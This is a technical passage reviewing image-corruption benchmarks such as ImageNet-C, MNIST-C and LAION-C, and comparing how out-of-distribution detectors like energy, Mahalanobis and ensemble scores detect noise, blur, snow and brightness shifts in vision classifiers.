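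The ImageNet-C project includes speckle noise as one of its extra corruptions, and the classifier should still label a speckled dog "dog". Outlier Exposure also uses speckle noise, but treats a speckled dog as an anomaly, for which the classifier should have equally low confidence in every class, including "dog". Hendrycks and Dietterich worked on both projects at about the same time.

### The overlay formula

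An overlay puts something on top of part of an image, such as a scribble, a sticker or a block of colour. A single formula covers nearly all of them:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,c$$

For each pixel, $x$ is the original value, $c$ is the colour of the overlay and $m$ is the mask, a number from 0 to 1. The overlay leaves the photograph untouched where $m = 0$ and hides it completely where $m = 1$. A watermark would have values of $m$ in between. The colour can vary from pixel to pixel, as it does in a printed sticker.

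Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives the change at each pixel, $m(c - x)$. An overlay therefore changes the image more when it is larger, more opaque or more different in colour from what it covers. A mid-grey sticker on a mid-grey wall does not change the pixels.

Suppose an image is mid-grey all over, with every pixel at 0.5, and a black square covers 1% of it. Each covered pixel changes by 0.5, and the mean squared change over the whole image is

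$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0025$$

Suppose the same grey image instead receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected squared change at every pixel is $0.05^2$, also 0.0025. By this measure the two alterations are equally strong, although one is confined to a small area and the other affects the whole image.

The square and the noise leave very different traces. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square is about 22 pixels wide and shifts the average brightness of the area it covers by 0.5. Noise mostly cancels out over an area of that size, typically shifting the average by only about 0.002. But the noise affects every part of the image, while the square leaves everything outside it unchanged. A detector that examines fine texture could find the noise and miss the square, while one that looks for unexpected objects could do the reverse. A single figure for the amount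 of change is not enough to predict which alteration a given detector will find.

A more transparent patch must likewise cover more area to produce the same mean squared change. A half-transparent black square changes each pixel it covers in the grey image by 0.25, so it must cover 4% of the image to give a mean squared change of 0.0025.

### Setting the amount of cover

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) uses the most exact settings. Its mid-grey overlays cover from 0% to 100% of a photograph in steps of 5%, and the program makes each overlay cover exactly the chosen percentage. Some overlays hide a connected area, such as a blackout that slides in from the left or a row of six vertical bars. Others scatter the same amount of grey over the image as streaks of rain, snowflakes one to three pixels wide, or cells of a 10-by-10 grid. When the covered area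 is the same, any difference in results must come from the pattern and which parts of the vehicle it hides.

*iSight* controls the covered area more loosely. Its program places one to four black or grey rectangles at random, each covering at least 2% of the image. The maximum size per rectangle rises from 5% at level 1 to 15% at level 4. Higher levels cover more of the image on average, but not in every case. Four small rectangles at level 4 can cover as little as 8% of an image without overlapping, while two large ones at level 2 can cover 16%.

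Artificial cover seems to be a fair substitute for real obstruction when comparing classifiers. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) tested models on photographs of objects behind real obstructions and on clear photographs with artificial cover added. The models ranked similarly but not identically on the two sets, so artificial cover is more reliable for identifying large differences in accuracy than small ones.

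### Lines on digits

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 alterations to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One draws a dotted line across the digit at a random angle, and another draws a zigzag in the same way. A third, the stripe, inverts the pixels in a vertical band, which fits the overlay formula if $c = 1 - x$.

MNIST-C applies each alteration at one strength, compared with five in ImageNet-C. Mu and Gilmer began with 31 candidate alterations and adjusted each until it lowered the accuracy of neural networks but left the digit recognisable, which they checked by eye. This selection makes it easier to justify keeping the original images' labels than it is for ImageNet-C at severity 5. It also favours alterations that lower classifiers' accuracy, so average accuracy on MNIST-C is a poor measure of how well a network classifies damaged images in general.

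A simple network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits, 98.1% of digits with a dotted line added and 91.8% of digits with a zigzag added. Moving the digit to another part of the image reduced accuracy to 56.3%, although every stroke remained intact. The amount of damage to an image is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier will get it wrong.

After further training on digits with zigzags, the network classified 99.1% of such digits correctly. The test measures how the network responds to something unfamiliar only if the training data contained no zigzags.

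Digits are also a limited guide to photographs. An added zigzag can look like part of a digit because both consist of bright strokes on a dark background, while a pen line across a photograph of a dog looks much less like part of the dog.

### Shapes and stickers on photographs

LAION-C uses photographs from the ImageNet validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "chair". Two of its six alterations are overlays. One scatters squares, circles, stars and other shapes over the picture. The other adds "stickers", 16-by-16-pixel patches cut from other ImageNet photographs. The remaining four change the entire image, for instance by turning it into a mosaic of other pictures or by changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

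| Level | Number of shapes | Share of object covered | Number of stickers | Share of object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 61.9% | 100 | 65.8% |
| 2 | 300 | 72.5% | 200 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 85.4% | 400 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 800 | 90.2% | 600 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 93.2% | 1,200 | 91.6% |

Even LAION-C's mildest sticker level hides well over half of the object, so the dataset has nothing comparable to a small sticker in a corner. At the later levels, coverage also grows more slowly than the number of stickers. Going from 600 stickers to 1,200 covers only about two more percentage points of the object, because most of the new stickers land on old ones.

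Li, Klein and colleagues had 19 people classify the altered pictures after looking at each for 2.5 seconds. Across the five levels, participants correctly classified an average of 34.3% of the pictures with shapes and 29.1% of those with stickers. Guessing would give about 6%. The best model in the main comparison reached 81.0% and 53.4%, respectively. The researchers suspect that such models use the parts of the background that remain visible between the stickers.

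The background of an altered image may still suggest its label. For example, open water around the edges may suggest "boat" when hardly any boat is visible. The team set the strongest levels of alteration so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance.

### Scribbles on photographs

None of these collections has random scribbles on photographs. MNIST-C adds lines, but to images that aren't photographs. LAION-C has photographs without lines, and ImageNet-W, which *SwordBench* also uses, puts watermarks on ImageNet photographs. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) covers silhouettes, rather than photographs, with randomly oriented white strokes, whose number and width grow in proportion to a severity setting between 0 and 1. This procedure is suitable for scribbles. The inked photographs of skin lesions have real marks rather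 than random ones.

Hand-drawn marks on photographs appear in research on adversarial attacks, where people search for a mark that fools a particular classifier. In *Adversarial Doodles* (2023), a program finds a doodle that changes the classifier's prediction, and a person copies it by hand. During the search, the program tests slightly shifted and distorted versions of the doodle so that the attack still works when the copy is imprecise. Some of the results follow a describable pattern. For example, when the researchers drew a curve on the bodies of leopards in other photographs, the classifier labeled each one a mayfly. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that people with little or no training can cause misclassification by marking objects with a few straight lines copied from a sketch.

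These studies show that a few pen strokes can change a classifier's label. They don't measure how often ordinary scribbles do so, because an attack is designed to find the most damaging mark, while a corruption test averages over marks chosen without regard to their effect. A benchmark for ordinary scribbles would need random curves with fixed settings for number, width, colour and opacity. The overlay formula makes these images easy to produce, but someone would also need to check which objects remain recognisable.

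### Generative edits

An edited image is a photograph that someone has changed on purpose, by hand or with a generative model. Current editing models take a photograph and a written instruction, such as "replace one mug with another", and return an edited version. Unlike an overlay program, they do not start from a mask of the pixels to change. They may also adjust shadows and surroundings to make the new object fit, so researchers have to work out afterwards which pixels changed.

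Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, made paired edits of 6,500 photographs. Both edits in a pair replace the same object and come from the same editor. One replacement suits the scene, such as an ordinary ceramic mug. The other is meant to look wrong, such as a mug made of liquid, a cat with an extra head or a traffic barrier in place of a dining chair. A language model wrote the instructions, and four editors carried them out.

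Another program then estimated the changed region in each result. The team kept a pair only if its two regions, $M_P$ for the plausible edit and $M_A$ for the anomalous one, overlapped enough:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M_P \cap M_A|}{|M_P \cup M_A|} \geq 0.5$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Two regions of 100 pixels each that share 70 pixels have an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54, and pass the filter. If they share only 60, their IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the filter removes the pair. After filtering, 47,747 sets of three pictures remained.

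The two edits in a pair have the same background, editor and settings, so a difference in results is easier to attribute to how odd the new object looks. This comparison depends on the editor making the requested change. When three experts inspected 500 pairs, they could see the intended oddity in only 372.

Edits of this kind also break the convention of copying the original image's label to the altered one. If an editor replaces a dog with a cat, the old label is wrong even though the picture is clear. If the editor replaces the dog with an animal outside the classifier's list of classes, the edit introduces semantic novelty. Anyone testing a classifier on such images must relabel them first.

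### A forged picture and an unfamiliar one

Zhuang and colleagues built their pairs to test forensic tools, which are meant to mark altered pixels. They ran nine such tools on photographs from three sources and scored each by the IoU between the marked region and the estimated edit. Plausible edits were harder to locate than odd ones in 26 of the 27 combinations of tool and source. On scene photographs, for instance, FMAE's average IoU was 0.190 for plausible edits and 0.232 for odd ones. The gap remained in 25 of the 27 combinations when they compared only pairs whose pixels had changed by nearly the same amount.

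Two other checks suggest that the tools react partly to strangeness. In the 128 inspected pairs where the intended oddity had failed to appear, six of the nine tools located the plausible edit better. Every tool also marked some pixels as edited in a set of 500 unedited photographs that looked odd because of perspective or viewpoint. The average area marked ranged from 0.37% of the picture for one tool to 11.99% for another.

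Detecting forgeries and detecting unfamiliar images are different tasks. A picture is a forgery because of its history, so an edited image would still be a forgery even if it happened to match the original pixel for pixel. Whether a picture is out-of-distribution for a classifier depends on how it compares with the training images, regardless of how it was made.

A flawless edit may cause no distribution shift. Suppose an editor swaps brown mugs for blue ones, and the classifier's training photographs already contain plenty of blue mugs in similar kitchens. If the edited pictures follow the same distribution as the training pictures, a detector that sees only the finished image cannot do better than an AUROC of 50%. Real edits may leave faint traces in the pixels, which would count as a covariate shift even if no person could see them. Zhuang and colleagues tested only forensic tools on the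 paired edits, so their results don't show whether detectors built on classifiers can detect such traces.

If a test counts every edited photograph as out-of-distribution, a detector loses points for accepting the blue mug. Accepting it would be a serious miss when checking evidence in court, but the right decision for a system that only has to recognise mugs.

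## How classifier-based detectors respond to noise, blur and weather effects

A post-hoc detector uses values that the classifier computes when it labels an image. Noise, blur and snow change these values by different amounts in different layers, so how well a detector works depends on which values it uses and how it combines them.

### A noisy photograph, layer by layer

Adding strong Gaussian noise to the photograph of the dog puts specks all over the picture. The network's first layers respond to small local patterns such as edges and specks, so their output changes everywhere. Later layers combine information from larger areas, where independent noise partly averages out, and training favours features that separate the classes. Much of the evidence of noise may therefore be gone by the last layer.

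In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts a picture into square patches and passes information between them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers. This small extra network rewrites the layer's output as a list of 2,048 numbers, nearly all of them zero. They plotted these lists for clean ImageNet photographs and for corrupted ones from ImageNet-C. In layers 4 and 7, the corrupted photographs lay apart from the clean ones and clustered by type of corruption. In the final layer, the two groups largely overlapped.

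A two-dimensional plot can distort distances between long vectors, but the detection results are consistent with it. The team's detector, SAID, compares an image's vector at each layer with the average vector for the predicted class, then averages the similarities across layers. When applied to one layer at a time, SAID detected ImageNet-C better in earlier layers, but it detected the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R best in the last layer.

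Late layers can also respond with features that don't match the picture. Karmacharya and colleagues had a language model describe what each feature responds to, then judge whether the strongest responses matched the picture. It found a match more often for ordinary photographs than for pictures with a changed appearance, and the gap was larger in later layers. A noisy picture of a dog can therefore produce features that are typical of ImageNet but wrong for a dog.

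### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest alternative to the maximum softmax probability is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit:

$$S_{\mathrm{ML}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{\mathrm{E}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

A high energy score here marks an in-distribution image, but some papers, including *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), put a minus sign in front of the score, so that a low energy marks one instead.

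The sharp dog had logits of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the noise lowers them to 2, 0.5 and 0.

| Score | Sharp dog | Noisy dog |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Maximum logit | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Energy | 4.17 | 2.31 |

A softmax threshold of 0.7 would accept both photographs, while an energy threshold of 3 would flag the noisy one. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows where the difference comes from:

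$$\log S_{\mathrm{MSP}} = S_{\mathrm{ML}} - S_{\mathrm{E}}$$

The noise lowers the maximum logit by 2.00 and the energy by 1.86. The softmax score reflects only the small difference between these drops, so a corruption that weakens the evidence for every class is easier to detect from the logits than from the softmax score.

Maximum logit and energy usually give similar results. With $K$ classes, energy is never below the maximum logit and never more than $\log K$ above it, and the two are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest. Neither score measures image quality directly, so both miss a corruption that leaves the logits unchanged or happens to raise one of them.

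### Distances between features

Distance scores compare the features of a new image with those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis score, engineers first compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of every class, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how the features vary around those averages. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

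$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(\mathbf{z} - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{z} - \mu_c)$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A shift of 1 in the first adds $1^2/2^2 = 0.25$ to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds $1^2/0.5^2 = 4$. The score is therefore most sensitive to features that hardly vary among clean photographs. If noise disturbs such a feature, the distance grows quickly, whether or not the feature matters for the label.

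The formula works at any layer. At an early layer, noise can push many features outside their usual range. Blur removes fine detail, which can leave the features closer to the average than those of a sharp photograph. The blurred image then has a smaller distance and looks more typical.

The nearest-neighbour score does without averages. It stores the features of many training images and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest of them, $\mathbf{z}_{(k)}$:

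$$S_{\mathrm{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}_{(k)} \rVert$$

The nearest-neighbour score suits classes whose features form several separate groups, but the detector must store and search a large collection of features. Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding middle layers to the last one substantially improved this score, which suggests that middle layers carry useful evidence of corruption. Adding them did not reliably help relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant of Mahalanobis distance that subtracts each image's distance to the average of the whole training set.

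### Mixed scores and edited features

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a confidence score with a distance. It starts from the main directions along which training features vary and takes the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them, $\mathbf{z}^{\perp}$. In the form that Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give, the score is

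$$S_{\mathrm{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha \lVert \mathbf{z}^{\perp} \rVert$$

The number $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a comparable scale. A corruption can lower the score by lowering the logits or by pushing the features in directions that are rare among clean photographs. If the corruption shrinks the features' component in those directions, the second term makes the corruption harder to detect.

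Three other methods edit the features or weights before computing a confidence score, usually energy:

- ReAct caps every feature at a ceiling $t$, so that $\tilde{z}_j = \min(z_j, t)$. It relies on the observation that unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits.
- ASH sets all but the largest features to zero. One version, ASH-S, also multiplies those that remain by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the remaining ones.
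- DICE edits the classification layer instead. It keeps the weights that contribute most to the logits and sets the rest to zero.

ReAct caps unusually large features, so it helps only with corruptions that produce them. If noise weakens the features evenly, there is nothing to cap. ASH-S keeps the largest features and multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those kept. With features of 4, 3, 2 and 1, keeping the top two gives $r = 10/7$ and a multiplier of about 4.2. The method assumes that no feature is negative, which holds for ResNet-50 but not for many newer networks. With features of 4, 3, −2 and −6, $r$ is −1/7 and the multiplier is about 0.87, so ASH-S shrinks the features it should enlarge. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on new classes, ASH-S reached an AUROC of 89.7% with ResNet-50 and 22.7% with a vision transformer.

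### The BROAD benchmark

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built BROAD to test whether detectors developed for new classes also notice other changes. The in-distribution images come from ImageNet-1K, and twelve other datasets represent five types of shift:

- New classes come from iNaturalist (plants and animals), OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O.
- Adversarial attacks add small, calculated changes to an image to make a classifier fail. BROAD uses two methods of attack, PGD and AutoAttack.
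- Synthetic images come from two generative models, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, which produced 25 pictures per ImageNet class.
- Corruptions are defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness from ImageNet-C, all at severity 5.
- Multiple labels means 2,000 photographs that each show at least two known classes at a substantial size, such as a banana beside a cup.

The evaluation covered 17 existing detectors on a ViT, which labels 85.3% of clean photographs correctly, and on ResNet-50, which labels 74.2% correctly. It excluded detectors that need unfamiliar images for training. The main results are for shift detection, in which a detector should flag every altered image, including those the classifier labels correctly. The table gives AUROC in per cent, rounded to one decimal, with the ViT first and ResNet-50 second.

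| Score | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.6 / 67.3 | 58.5 / 61.2 | 64.8 / 55.6 | 78.6 / 86.7 | 71.9 / 67.5 |
| Maximum logit | 95.3 / 73.7 | 59.7 / 59.6 | 66.1 / 57.7 | 83.6 / 90.9 | 71.6 / 62.8 |
| Energy | 95.5 / 73.8 | 59.7 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 57.7 | 83.8 / 91.1 | 71.3 / 61.6 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 53.4 / 63.5 | 67.7 / 55.0 | 54.9 / 56.2 | 31.5 / 76.5 | 63.4 / 36.8 |
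| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 / 72.3 | 74.8 / 68.9 | 69.0 / 55.4 | 83.3 / 75.2 | 63.4 / 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 / 72.7 | 85.6 / 71.5 | 72.5 / 60.9 | 95.6 / 89.4 | 26.1 / 30.0 |
| ViM | 95.8 / 81.6 | 56.9 / 62.9 | 61.0 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 87.0 | 68.5 / 49.0 |
| ReAct | 95.5 / 79.7 | 60.7 / 61.5 | 66.0 / 54.2 | 83.7 / 89.8 | 71.8 / 63.9 |
| ASH | 95.5 / 73.9 | 59.7 / 69.6 | 65.9 / 57.9 | 83.8 / 91.1 | 71.3 / 61.7 |
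| DICE | 55.7 / 74.5 | 78.3 / 58.8 | 77.8 / 59.4 | 86.7 / 91.4 | 61.2 / 60.0 |

The energy score detects corruptions better than the softmax score by about five points on both networks, as the noisy dog example suggests. On the ViT, averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers gives the best result, far better than using the first block or the last layer alone. BROAD does not list results for the layers in between, but they must supply much of the evidence, which fits what Karmacharya and colleagues saw in layers 4 and 7.

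The refinements that help detect new classes do little for corruptions. On ResNet-50, ReAct raises the AUROC of energy from 73.80% to 79.70% for new classes but lowers it from 91.14% to 89.82% for corruptions. ViM gains almost eight points on new classes and loses four on corruptions. On the ViT, ASH and energy have identical figures in every column, so ASH's editing of the activations evidently had almost no effect. Guglielmo and Masana got far worse results from ASH than from energy on their own vision transformer, so implementation details matter a great deal.

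A detector that does well on one type of shift may not do well on another. On the ViT, DICE was better than energy at detecting corruptions but close to chance at detecting new classes.

### When the score is below 50

On the ViT, the first-block Mahalanobis score has a corruption AUROC of 31.47%, so it rates corrupted images as more in-distribution than clean ones more often than not. For snow alone, its AUROC is 7.00%, which means it rates the snowy photograph as more in-distribution in 93% of snowy-clean pairs.

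A toy case shows how a distance can produce this. Suppose a layer has one feature, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in clean photographs. A corruption makes the pictures more alike and reduces the standard deviation to 0.2. Corrupted images now lie closer to the mean than most clean ones. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a clean image has the smaller distance in a share of pairs equal to

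$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.2) \approx 0.126$$

AUROC is then 12.6%, although the corruption has changed the feature drastically. The detector misses this because it only treats large distances as suspicious.

Something similar may explain the snow result. On the ViT, Guille-Escuret and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to the class token, an extra token that collects information from the image patches to predict the final label. After one block, the class token has had little opportunity to collect information specific to the object. Snow and added brightness both make a picture paler and more uniform, and they gave the two lowest results, 7.00% and 15.39%.

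Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC for snow from 7.00% to 93.00%, but lower it for noise from 62.54% to 37.46%. A detector with an AUROC near 0% does contain information, but using it requires knowing in advance which corruption will occur, and people running a system don't know that.

The AUROC of confidence scores can also fall below 50%. When the PGD attack targeted the ViT itself, it reduced accuracy to 0.46%, and the softmax score had an AUROC of 26.64%. The network mislabeled nearly all the attacked images but was more confident about them than about clean ones.

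### New classes and the selection of ImageNet-O

The easier shift to detect seems to depend on the network. With the softmax score, the ViT does better on new classes (90.56%) than on corruptions (78.62%), while ResNet-50 does much better on corruptions (86.71%) than on new classes (67.25%).

Much of this reversal comes from the choice of test images. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, designed ImageNet-O to be difficult. They took ImageNet-22K, removed the ImageNet-1K classes, and ran the remaining pictures through a ResNet-50. They kept pictures that it assigned to a known class with high confidence, then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. Because the selection used the ResNet-50's softmax score, that score is bound to do badly on this set.

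BROAD's appendix lists the three new-class sets separately for ResNet-50:

| Score | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.34 | 84.85 | 28.55 |
| Energy | 90.63 | 89.03 | 41.75 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.18 | 69.32 | 84.45 |
| ViM | 88.15 | 88.05 | 68.45 |

Without ImageNet-O, the softmax average for new classes rises from 67.25% to 86.60%, almost equal to the 86.71% for corruptions, so ResNet-50 no longer appears weak on new classes. The average also hides a large difference between energy and last-layer Mahalanobis, which score similarly overall (73.80% and 72.32%) but fail on opposite sets.

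On the ViT, dropping ImageNet-O widens the gap instead, to 94.69% for new classes against 78.62% for corruptions, so the selection does not explain why corruptions are harder there. Comparing networks on ImageNet-O still requires care, because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the set becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, and many published vision transformers were pretrained on that larger dataset.

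### Blur, noise, snow and brightness separately

Accuracy in this table is the share of corrupted photographs that the classifier still labels correctly. The other columns give AUROC in per cent.

| Network and corruption | Accuracy | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis, first block | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, blur | 15.04 | 94.05 | 96.62 | 46.35 | 68.85 | 92.87 |
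| ResNet-50, noise | 5.68 | 94.88 | 97.86 | 98.34 | 96.44 | 99.52 |
| ResNet-50, snow | 15.58 | 87.57 | 94.29 | 88.67 | 78.72 | 91.28 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 55.64 | 70.32 | 75.78 | 72.70 | 56.96 | 73.99 |
| ViT, blur | 42.09 | 88.83 | 94.54 | 40.95 | 82.32 | 99.74 |
| ViT, noise | 42.85 | 85.71 | 91.20 | 62.54 | 97.22 | 99.99 |
| ViT, snow | 56.82 | 77.11 | 83.48 | 7.00 | 85.07 | 96.14 |
| ViT, brightness | 76.12 | 62.82 | 66.11 | 15.39 | 68.56 | 86.31 |

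Corruptions that lower the classifier's accuracy more are mostly easier to detect from its softmax score. With ResNet-50, noise is the easiest to detect and leaves under 6% of labels correct, while brightness is the hardest and leaves more than half correct. The ViT handles all four corruptions better than ResNet-50, but its softmax score is worse at detecting each of them.

All-layer Mahalanobis on the ViT is an exception to this pattern. It detects brightened photographs with an AUROC of 86.31%, although the network still labels three quarters of them correctly. Brightening changes the features in the middle layers even when the predicted label stays the same.

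Detection of noise and blur differs most in ResNet-50's first block, where the Mahalanobis score reaches 98.34% for noise but only 46.35% for blur, slightly worse than guessing. Noise adds fine detail that clean photographs lack, while blur removes detail and leaves smooth areas, which are also common in clean photographs, such as in sky and walls. Blur also accounts for most of the gap between ViM and energy on ResNet-50, where ViM scores 83.90% and energy scores 96.62%.

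DICE has an unusual pattern of results on the ViT compared with the other detectors. Its AUROC is 82.13% for brightness, sixteen points above energy's, but 80.85% for noise, ten points below energy's. The two detectors have fairly similar averages but would fail on different photographs.

Lower confidence on corrupted photographs is a drawback when a detector is supposed to accept them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The detectors' AUROC for separating known from new classes was more than 20% lower when the known classes came from ImageNet-C instead of clean ImageNet. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* applies severity-5 corruptions to both known and new classes, so detectors cannot use the presence of corruption to identify the new ones.

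### Detecting errors caused by corruption

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested error detection, in which detectors had to accept clean photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and reject corrupted photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. This table compares the results for corruptions with those for ordinary mistakes on clean photographs, again with the ViT first.

| Score | All corrupted images | Corrupted images labelled wrongly | Clean images labelled wrongly |
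|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.62 / 86.71 | 95.75 / 95.93 | 89.16 / 86.31 |
| Energy | 83.83 / 91.14 | 95.01 / 96.61 | 78.35 / 76.02 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 31.47 / 76.52 | 30.70 / 76.47 | 48.23 / 51.25 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 95.55 / 89.42 | 99.10 / 89.90 | 54.93 / 54.69 |

The softmax score gains 17 points on the ViT because the test no longer includes the harder cases. These cases are harder because the classifier tends to be more confident about corrupted photographs it gets right and less confident about clean ones it gets wrong.

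All-layer Mahalanobis reaches 99.10% when detecting the ViT's errors on corrupted images, but does little better than guessing when detecting its errors on clean images. It catches the errors on corrupted images because it detects the corruption. The softmax score does well on both kinds of image, so it responds to the errors themselves.

The paper finds that detectors rank similarly at detecting shifts and at detecting the errors those shifts cause, and concludes that the two aims may not conflict. But its test could not have revealed a conflict, because it leaves out the corrupted photographs that the classifier classifies correctly, which are the images on which the aims differ. For brightness on the ViT, these make up 76% of the corrupted set. A detector that flags all of them is not penalized in this test, but the full task of failure detection would require it to accept them.

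### The Gaussian-mixture ensemble

Because different scores fail on different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several. For each image, they put the scores of existing detectors into a short list $\mathbf{s}$ and modelled how such lists are distributed for ordinary photographs. The model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $n$ bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s};\, \mathbf{m}_i, \mathbf{C}_i)$$

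The new detection score is the probability density $p(\mathbf{s})$ of the list of scores $\mathbf{s}$. A list can be unusual even if each score in it is ordinary. For instance, the maximum logit and the softmax score tend to rise and fall together, so a fairly high value of one with a fairly low value of the other is suspicious, but a simple average of the two would miss it.

They fitted the mixture, which has ten bell-shaped components, to the correctly labelled photographs among 45,000 held-out ImageNet images. They chose the number of components, and chose between closely related scores, by how well the results detected mistakes on clean photographs. They used no shifted images for the fitting or for these choices.

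The version designed for the ViT combines eight scores and has an average AUROC of 84.42% over the five types of shift, compared with 77.56% for the best single detector. On ResNet-50, the corresponding version reaches 73.87%. The paper reports a gain of 4.04 points on ResNet-50, but this is the gain over ReAct. The best single detector in the paper's table is SHE, which compares features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. SHE reaches 71.93%, so the gain over it is 1.94 points.

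Ensembling helps even less with corruptions. On the ViT, the eight-score ensemble reaches an AUROC of 92.76%, below the 95.55% of all-layer Mahalanobis, one of its component scores. It takes 11.5 times as long as ordinary classification on the ViT and 13.9 times as long on ResNet-50. A faster five-score ensemble takes 1.25 and 1.19 times as long, respectively, with AUROCs of 91.57% and 91.59%. All-layer Mahalanobis alone takes 1.23 times as long on the ViT. An ensemble is therefore worth the extra computation when the type of shift is unknown, but it is a poor choice when the main concern is noise or blur.

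### Results since BROAD

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19 corruptions at all five severities, which allows a direct comparison on the four corruptions in BROAD. All figures are AUROC in per cent at severity 5.

| Detector and network | Blur | Noise | Snow | Brightness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROAD: Mahalanobis, all layers, ViT | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 86.3 | 95.6 |
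| BROAD: DICE, ResNet-50 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 76.2 | 91.4 |
| ASH, ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 95.5 | 77.1 | 92.6 |
| RankFeat, ResNetv2-101 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 89.6 | 95.4 |
| MOODv2, BEiTv2 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 77.2 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| DisCoPatch | 99.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 98.0 |

DisCoPatch scores higher than the best results in BROAD for snow and brightness, by more than eight points for brightness. It is a separate network trained to tell real patches of a photograph from artificial ones, so it doesn't use the classifier. For blur and noise, all-layer Mahalanobis on the ViT still scores slightly higher and is already close to the maximum.

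It is hard to tell whether classifier-based detectors have improved on ResNet-50, because differences of a point or two between papers may come from details of the set-up. ASH, for example, has a mean of 92.6% here and 91.1% in BROAD, with the same type of network and the same corruptions. MOODv2, which uses a large transformer, gets 99.6% on the new classes of iNaturalist but only 62.2% on brightness.

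Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50 in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tuned every detector only on new classes, without any corrupted images. A detector based on Gram matrices, which record how features occur together, came first with 88.04%. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, followed with 86.29%. The nearest-neighbour score reached 84.95%, ViM 84.85%, energy 82.54% and the softmax score 78.54%. ViM scored higher than energy in this test but lower in BROAD, so the earlier result for ViM does not hold for corruptions in general.

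Two results conflict more seriously with other papers. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 46.70%, whereas the equal-weight average in BROAD had 89.42%. The standard method learns a weight for each layer from examples of unfamiliar images. Weights that suit new classes could easily be wrong for corruptions, which would explain the low score. RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features before classification, got 61.89% in the test by Mondal and colleagues. With a larger network, it averaged 91.3% over all the corruptions and severities that Caetano and colleagues tried.

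Most of these averages are lower than BROAD's because BROAD used only the strongest setting. For ASH on ResNet-50, Caetano and colleagues measured:

| Severity | Blur | Noise | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 97.2 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 95.5 | 77.1 |

Noise is fairly hard to detect at severity 1 and almost perfectly detectable at severity 5. Snow is slightly harder to detect at severity 3 than at severity 2.

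BROAD also reports only AUROC, because Guille-Escuret and colleagues considered FPR95 redundant. For snow at severity 5, ASH has an AUROC of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 21.9%, so it misclassifies more than a fifth of either the clean or the snowy images, depending on how FPR95 is defined.

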